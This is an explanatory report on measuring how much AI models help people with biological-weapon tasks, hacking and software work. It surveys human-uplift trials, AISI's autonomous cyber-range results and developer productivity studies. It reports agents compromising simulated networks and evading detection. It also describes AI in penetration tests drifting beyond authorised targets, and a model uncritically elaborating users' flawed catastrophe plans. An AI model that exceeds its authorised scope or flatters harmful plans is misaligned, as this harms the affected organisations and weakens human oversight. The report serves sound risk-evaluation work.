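Anthropic has tested a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, with more skilled users. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks (Anthropic, 2026), describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training but no background in biological weapons or defence wrote a complete procedure for recovering a difficult virus. Twelve used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Each had 16 hours.

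Graders marked the procedures out of 96. People with Mythos Preview earned an average of 64% of the marks, compared with 37% for the internet group. The graders also checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Procedures written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and those written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best one had two critical failures.

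Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone, as an agent with extra tools. Its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the average for biologists who used it, so the AI-alone result predicted the joint result well for this task. The task suited the model because the end product was a document. As Anthropic stresses, there is still a large gap between writing such a procedure and carrying it out.

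The model's scores on automated tests were a poorer guide. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.574, while experts averaged 0.221. Yet nearly every procedure people wrote with the model's help contained at least four fatal errors, which a reader might not guess from these scores alone.

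An evaluator who ranked models by a single trial this small could also easily get the order wrong. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people using its successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete the task and the later groups had three, which may explain some of the difference.

In another trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Expert graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, so a person who starts with a bad idea may end up with a longer and more convincing version of it. In a separate exercise, more than a dozen experts probed the model and scored how useful it was. Several thought it helped most where the user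 knew least, but one cautioned that people find it hard to notice errors outside their own field.

Companies are treating the newest models as dangerous without waiting for laboratory trials. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, notes that Anthropic already assumes several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The remaining question for Anthropic is how much the models help experts. The review urges the company to run more evaluations with human participants.

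The physical trials by Active Site, Los Alamos and AISI all used models from 2025 or earlier. Some newer tests of AI alone try to resemble ordinary lab work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because the tidy images chosen for scientific papers may hide how ambiguous ordinary results are. Such a test could catch the kind of bad advice that misled Active Site's novices, but it can't show whether a novice would take a usable photograph, give it to the model and act correctly on the reply.

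### What forecasters expected

Few people saw the Active Site result coming. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete the core tasks:

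| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecast fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Most forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do in general and how much AI would help them. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. Their main mistake was overestimating novices in general, since their medians imply that AI would make novices only about 1.3 times as successful, which is close to the trial's pooled estimates. The medians for all forecasters imply a factor of more than two.

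The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

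A small revision is reasonable because the definition includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether AI helps novices, and because experts or governments could also cause an outbreak. The forecasters had also disagreed with each other by far more than they revised their estimates. In the original survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. This range became much narrower after the forecasters saw the results and each other's forecasts.

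Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how a different result would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would more than double, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters don't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much bad advice had contributed to the failures, so the forecasts may now be too low.

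### Why a trial can understate or overstate risk

Active Site's participants probably got less help from the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though models can often help diagnose a problem from a photograph. They couldn't study at home or ask another person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. An attacker could spend a year on the same work and become much better at using the models.

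The trial also tested models that companies had already replaced by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. By METR's count, four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and participants received two of them only in its last few weeks. The trial used ordinary chatbots, not specialised biology tools or software that connects a model to laboratory equipment.

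None of these trials had experts use AI in a laboratory. Novices may be the wrong group to study if a little help makes more difference to someone who is already close to succeeding. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A team could also divide the work between people with different skills. METR considers trials with expert teams essential but much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the goal is something new. Such trials would also need stricter oversight, because the participants might discover something dangerous.

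Other features of the trial could make it overstate the risk. Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The researchers also split the procedure into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so nobody had to carry a single project from beginning to end. Participants used models without safety classifiers, while most attackers would have to get past the classifiers or settle for a model that lacks them.

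Providing a stocked laboratory raises the success rate both with and without AI, so it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the difference that AI makes. AI might be more useful for finding equipment or planning a whole project than for the tasks in the trial. In that case, the trial would overstate how many novices could succeed but understate how much AI helps them. Evaluators therefore need to decide whether they are estimating the success rate or the effect of AI before they adjust the result.

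### Regular trials as a check on benchmarks

METR's proposal for twice-yearly trials comes from one of the people who ran the Active Site trial. If novices' results rise along with benchmark scores, companies can put more trust in quick tests between trials. If novices' results stay flat while scores rise, the benchmark is measuring something that doesn't help people in the laboratory.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. METR estimates that one leading biology benchmark cost $0.4 million to create and another $2.9 million. A benchmark is normally better value because testers can rerun it on every new model. But it becomes much less useful for ruling out danger once models outscore experts, which METR observes now tends to happen within months.

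Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, including designing the tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants. METR thinks that a permanent team funded by several AI companies or by government institutes could work faster. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. In a period of rapid change, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as companies release new models.

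However, repeating the same design twice a year would not be enough. With about 75 people per group and success rates near 6%, each new trial would again miss most effects smaller than a tripling of the odds. Researchers could recruit several hundred people per group, combine the results of successive trials, or judge the models mainly by intermediate steps, which many more participants complete. Intermediate steps give clearer results but less direct evidence that anyone could finish the job.

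METR also advises companies to decide in advance what result would make them act, and gives a 15-percentage-point improvement as an example of a result that would matter. Safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous requests can take months to develop. A company that started work on them only after a trial found a large effect would have to leave the model poorly protected in the meantime or withdraw it.

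## Hacking: autonomous scores against trials with people

Hacking takes place almost entirely on a computer, so an agent can attempt every step itself. An agent's autonomous score should therefore be a better guide to what people could do with it in hacking than in biology. However, most of the trials with people used models from 2025, and the best agents can now complete whole attacks on simulated networks.

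### What agents can do alone

A model's time horizon is the length of hacking task it can complete 80% of the time. AISI calculates it from the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. To set those lengths, AISI timed security experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

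AISI estimates how fast the horizon is growing by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each point in time. Its estimate of the doubling time was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any single model gave February estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated 5.7 months for hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

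Two models from April 2026 went far beyond AISI's trend. The institute has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would have taken about two years, but Mythos Preview came out about seven months after Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacking model of its time, however. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so AISI can't tell how much more the newest models can do.

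The institute's cyber ranges became too easy as well. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak route planted by testers.

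AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Because both Astra models succeeded in every run they finished, the test can rank them only by speed and cost.

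AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). These conditions make the attack easier than a real one. AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing shows only the least a model can do.

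Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found a less even set of skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting software flaws. But it succeeded only 52% of the time at evasion, which means avoiding detection, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It also failed against fully hardened targets. AISI, by contrast, thinks Zero Energy supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that rating by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. Irregular and AISI probably define "hardened" differently.

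### A randomised trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps less-skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and the models included o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked on three simulated attacks, each a chain of challenges covering the whole attack.

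AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed a whole chain, at any skill level. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background.

A real 18-point increase would be worrying, and a trial of this size could easily miss it. If half the participants were novices, about 39 in each group, and AI raised their completion rate from 30% to 48%, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 3-point decrease to a 39-point increase. Like the Active Site trial in biology, this trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

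The trial doesn't establish that AI made people faster either. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these gains weren't statistically significant. The comparison also excludes everyone who didn't finish. If AI helped some slow participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, their long times would make the comparison understate AI's benefit.

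Novices gained the most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it improved their work at every step. This could matter outside the trial, because a beginner who gets past the first obstacle may go on to learn the rest.

Safeguards probably reduced the benefit. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models and their safeguards together, while AISI's autonomous tests measure models with the safeguards off. By contrast, *Script Kiddie Uplift* tested ten models on eight hacking tasks simple enough for a novice, and they rarely refused. It also reports an experiment with 38 novices, in which those who received AI-written code got nearly one step further on average.

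### The same challenges, given to agents

RAND later gave the trial's challenges to AI agents, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were publicly available in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process stopped responding. In the earlier trial, people with chatbots from August 2025 had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

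The newer models were more capable, and they also ran commands themselves through Claude Code, whereas a person using a chatbot has to understand its advice, carry it out and report what happened. The rerun doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change. It also didn't include novices, some of whom might struggle to install the software or notice that it had stopped. In at least one case, an agent saved time by using progress that a different model had made on the same target.

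Even so, the rerun is strong evidence that the trial's low completion rates no longer apply. If an agent can finish a challenge from a simple instruction, a novice needs to do little more than give that instruction. Although the randomised trial was the better experiment, an evaluator who relied on it in mid-2026 would have reached the wrong conclusion about current models.

Safeguards on commercial models offer limited protection against skills at this level, because downloadable models soon catch up. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released in June 2026, performed about as well on the institute's narrow hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February. It estimated that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months in earlier evaluations. If that gap holds, a downloadable model could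 match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027.

### People and agents in the same competition

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared people using AI with agents working alone on the same tasks. The researchers held a 24-hour university competition with 17 capture-the-flag challenges, newly written so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and used an AI assistant that offered Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The researchers also ran the same models in four agent programs without human help, allowing up to three attempts per challenge.

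The best agent, a proprietary security program running Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost roughly $95 in model usage. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, enough for third place.

The number of challenges that a model solved alone depended heavily on the agent program:

| Agent program | Solved with Sonnet 4.5 | Solved with Opus 4.1 | Solved with Haiku 3.5 |
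|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Claude Code | 11 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| NYU Agent | 7 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Cybench | 3 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 1 of 17 |

The two stronger programs let the model install tools and run commands directly, while the other two limited it to custom or fixed tools. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4.5 only in Cybench would have badly underestimated what it could do alone, and so probably also what people could do with it. With Haiku 3.5, even the best program solved only three challenges.

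#### Where people held the AI back

Most human teams scored lower than the best agent, even though they had access to the same models. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to poor instructions and missing context.

Before the competition, many participants said they would work with the assistant in small steps. In practice, they most often gave it the whole challenge to solve. When the assistant suggested a command, they usually ran it at once, and the median time before they sent back the output was 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands after reading them. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought these users did little more than pass commands and output between the model and the computer. An agent program does that faster and doesn't leave out error messages.

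People with little security knowledge often followed a wrong idea for a long time because they couldn't tell it was wrong. Some kept asking for a complete solution, hoping the next answer would work, but this succeeded only 13% of the time. Agents also got stuck repeating failed approaches, so a novice supervisor may not be much help to an agent that is stuck.

#### Where people helped

Experts improved the assistant's work by telling it what they suspected, which ideas seemed promising and what they had noticed about the target. Human teams did better than agents at reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), while agents did better at cryptography and forensics. On one challenge, about 92% of the agents succeeded, compared with 44% of the human teams.

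After the competition, the developers of the best agent gave it occasional hints on the five challenges it had failed. It solved two more, raising its score to 5,700 and putting it ahead of every human team. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, which its test environment didn't have. A person told it to examine the program's code instead and supplied a file it had been unable to download.

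This gain is a generous estimate of what people add. The helpers had built the agent. They worked only on challenges it had already failed, so they couldn't lower its score. The agent also got another try at each challenge, and some of those tries might have succeeded without hints. The extra 800 points must have come from one easy challenge worth 300 points and one medium challenge worth 500, so the help didn't lead the agent to solve any of the hardest ones.

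The two parts of the study measure different terms in the earlier formula for joint scores. The developers rescued two of the agent's five failures, so g was 40%. The ordinary participants showed how people can fail at tasks the model could have done alone, which raises l. No group worked without AI, so the study can't show how much the assistant improved people's scores.

In another student competition, held in 2025, teams could guide a model, let an agent run alone or combine the two. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, found that agents and combined entries completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing and tool use. But teams could earn up to 25% extra credit for autonomous or customised programs, which may have led stronger programmers to choose those approaches.

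### Penetration testers on an open-ended task

Organisations hire penetration testers to look for weaknesses in their systems. A penetration tester has no flag to find, and has to choose where to look, decide whether the evidence supports a finding and stay within the systems the client has authorised.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied penetration testing with 40 people. They matched participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair access to Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical simulated network, most of which they couldn't reach directly from outside.

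People with AI produced more valid findings than people without it, covered more machines and were more likely to find weaknesses in the internal network. However, the highest individual score went to someone without AI. The same AI system, run alone with the same testing budget, didn't gain a foothold on any internal machine.

An autonomous test would therefore have suggested that this system posed no danger to the internal network, even though it helped people get further into it. This supports the view that autonomous tests can understate risk from capable users. The evidence is limited because there was only one autonomous run, and another might have gone better. The researchers also chose the model partly because it seldom interrupted authorised security work, and stronger models were available. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy show that a stronger agent can get through a whole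 network without human help, although the two networks may differ in difficulty.

Using AI also sharply increased testing outside the authorised scope. Participants wanted the AI to find weaknesses, but they were also responsible for keeping it within the permitted systems. Recordings of the sessions showed that the AI's choice of targets could drift as it explored, and that participants' instructions sometimes contributed. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, 85% of whom would keep a person involved even if AI could do the whole job. The experiment suggests that a person's involvement won't be enough to enforce the limits of a test.

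### Whether AI helps novices or experts more

The largest comparison of skill levels comes from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and training. In a three-day contest with 36 challenges, it compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. In *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, Mitchell (2026) reports that the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall, but only 1.7 times as high among the top 5% of teams. The advantage peaked at 3.89 times for mid-level teams on medium-difficulty tasks. Lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it.

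A smaller ratio for the strongest teams doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gain. The best AI-assisted teams solved 27% of challenges and the best human-only teams 16%, a difference of 11 percentage points and a ratio of about 1.7. If AI had raised a weaker team's solve rate from 5% to 16%, the difference would also be 11 points, but the ratio would be 3.2. The extra challenges a strong team solves might also be harder, which would make its gain more dangerous.

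Teams also chose whether to use AI and which tools to use, so the AI-assisted teams may have been more skilled to begin with. Grouping teams by their results could also make AI look harmful to beginners even if it helped most of them. A weak team that AI lifts into the middle of the rankings no longer counts as weak, so the AI-assisted teams left at the bottom are the ones that AI failed to help.

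RAND's trial avoids both problems because it assigned AI at random and grouped people by skill. It suggests that novices gain more, but the evidence is too weak to settle the question. In the university competition, 85% of participants with little experience of either security or AI solved at most one challenge, while 91% of those with little security knowledge but more experience of AI solved several. Tang and colleagues measured AI experience partly by how many security challenges people had previously solved with AI, so the second group may have known more about hacking than its members reported.

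The most plausible pattern is that 2025 models helped people most with tasks slightly beyond what they could do alone. Novices gained on the easiest chain in RAND's trial because they could complete it with some help, while almost no one could complete the harder chains. Experts gained less on challenges they could already solve, but they could guide a model through harder ones.

Agents that can finish a task alone weaken this pattern. Someone who knows nothing about hacking and someone with ten years' experience will get much the same result if both type a simple instruction and wait. Skill will still matter on tasks that the agent can't finish, and those tasks are becoming harder.

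Evidence from real attackers is consistent with AI helping them more than before. Anthropic rated people who had used its models for hacking by how much risk the AI's help created. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of a year. The rise may have occurred because less-skilled people became more dangerous, skilled attackers started using AI more, or Anthropic got better at detecting serious cases.

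### What a person adds to an agent that can finish alone

The Astra models already succeed every time on Zero Energy, so an expert could at most make them faster or cheaper.

People can still add a lot where agents often fail. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of Irregular's evasion tasks. If an expert rescued 30% of its failures without spoiling any successes, the rate would rise to about 66%. Avoiding detection matters much more on a real network, where a security team may notice an intruder and shut it out, than on an unmonitored range. The autonomous tests that agents now pass therefore leave out the part of an attack where a skilled partner might be most useful.

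An attacker also has to get hold of a capable model. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and offers a version with fewer refusals only to approved security users. Someone who can get past those restrictions could do much more harm than someone who can't, even if neither knows how to hack. This advantage will shrink once an equally capable model can be downloaded.

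A current agent's autonomous score is a reasonable estimate of what a novice with unrestricted access to the agent could do with it on a poorly defended network. A year earlier, novices had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, and most failed. For an expert, the score is closer to a minimum of what the expert and agent could do together, provided the expert knows when not to intervene.

Neither estimate carries over directly to a defended network. None of these trials gave people a leading 2026 agent and an opponent who was trying to stop them. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out how AI helps defenders, and they call for evaluations in which people actively defend the target. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges and plans to run the next version of Zero Energy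 with one starting point outside the network and another inside it. Real networks aren't necessarily safe, since agents have already broken into real companies' systems during cyber tests.

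## Software: autonomous scores against supervised developers' output

AI companies watch their models' programming ability mainly because a model that codes well can help build its successors. If AI does much of that work, models could improve faster than anyone can test them or prepare safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* therefore sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI, rather than extra computing power, is a plausible cause of the speedup.

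Much of the evidence on this danger comes from agents that write code on their own. Inside a company, people choose the experiments, check the code and decide what to use. The danger depends on how much people and agents produce together, so anything that slows the people down also reduces the danger.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon for software tasks resembles AISI's measure for hacking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

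p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes an expert t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon completes 50% of 12-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

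GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours later that year, and Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few tasks that were hard for it. METR (2026) had enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

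METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Its update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), finds that models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that these skills are becoming more difficult to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models do worse at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. They still rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

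The growth rate of AI time horizons is more trustworthy than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the horizon also may not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

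### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

In early 2025, METR tested how AI affected the real work of 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them roughly 20% faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

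Time horizons had been growing exponentially for years by then, which gave no reason to expect developers to slow down. The mismatch may be partly because METR's benchmark compares agents with people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on their first day. A developer who knows a project well needs less time, so an agent can save them less.

### Why the second trial gave no clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Over 800 tasks, the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

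METR (2026) does not trust these estimates, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also discouraged people from joining. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long each task took.

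Holding back tasks from a trial can hide a large benefit. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. If AI made no difference to seven of them and cut the other three to one hour each, it would reduce the total from 100 hours to 73. But if the developer submitted only the seven tasks that AI didn't speed up, the trial would show no benefit.

In February 2026, METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" for how much. The earlier slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but it remains the best evidence that users can wrongly believe they are faster.

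That makes it hard to interpret a survey METR published in May, which asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent said tasks went three times as fast, but the median estimates for the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the question's wording. For example, someone may use AI to build in an hour a dashboard that would have taken a week but that the project hardly needed.

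The survey adds evidence that faster work doesn't bring an equal gain in useful work, even by workers' own estimates. The numbers are less reliable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public work by only two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

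### Real output from AI-assisted teams

Two 2026 studies measured developers' output directly instead of asking developers about it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. It counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the product.

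The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise.

How much of the doubling came from AI is less certain. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for company-wide trends by looking at developers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 46%. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, so it could have come from better models and automated reviewers or from something unrelated to AI. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so a typical company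 might gain less.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated output of people who adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work independently:

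| Type of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't increase in any of the four.

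Both studies measured pull requests and found that they at least doubled. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure releases, so the company they studied could also have shipped much less extra software than the increase in pull requests suggests.

### When checking sets the limit

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links. If a product needs several steps and AI speeds up only some of them, the slow steps limit output. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and four to check. If an agent writes it ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 hours to 4.6, so the team gets about 2.2 times as much done. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, output would be only 2.5 times its original level. If the company then automated three-quarters of the checking, and the automated checks took almost no time, output with the original agent would be 6.25 times its original level.

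An autonomous score measures how well a model writes code, so on this account it overstates how much the model raises developers' output while people check the work. Once a company drops or automates the checks, output can jump even if the model hasn't changed.

Demirer and colleagues estimate how well extra AI output can make up for a lack of human effort at the next step. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which means that it can do so only poorly. For a single step where both inputs matter equally, output is:

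output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work arriving from the previous step, and H is the human effort available to deal with it. Both start at 1. Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%, and no increase in A alone can raise output by more than 26%. Doubling both doubles the output.

### Evidence for and against a review bottleneck

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The median reviewer kept leaving written comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. The steady rate of commenting is what we would expect if careful checking takes a fixed amount of human time.

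The company kept up by checking less of the code by hand. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests also tripled, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Even so, pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review than others of similar size by the same author. Extra corrections are an unlikely cause, because these pull requests didn't go through more rounds of review, but they may have been more complex in ways the study couldn't measure.

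Reviewers elsewhere report the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a 2026 survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents said that more pull requests have needed review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did, though this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. But among the heavily automated contributors they call "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

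Reviewing agents' output is also a problem for scientists outside software. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of coding agents work on theoretical research for a few weeks, and estimate that reviewing all the output would take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. A computer had verified some of the proofs step by step, which removes much of the checking, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should.

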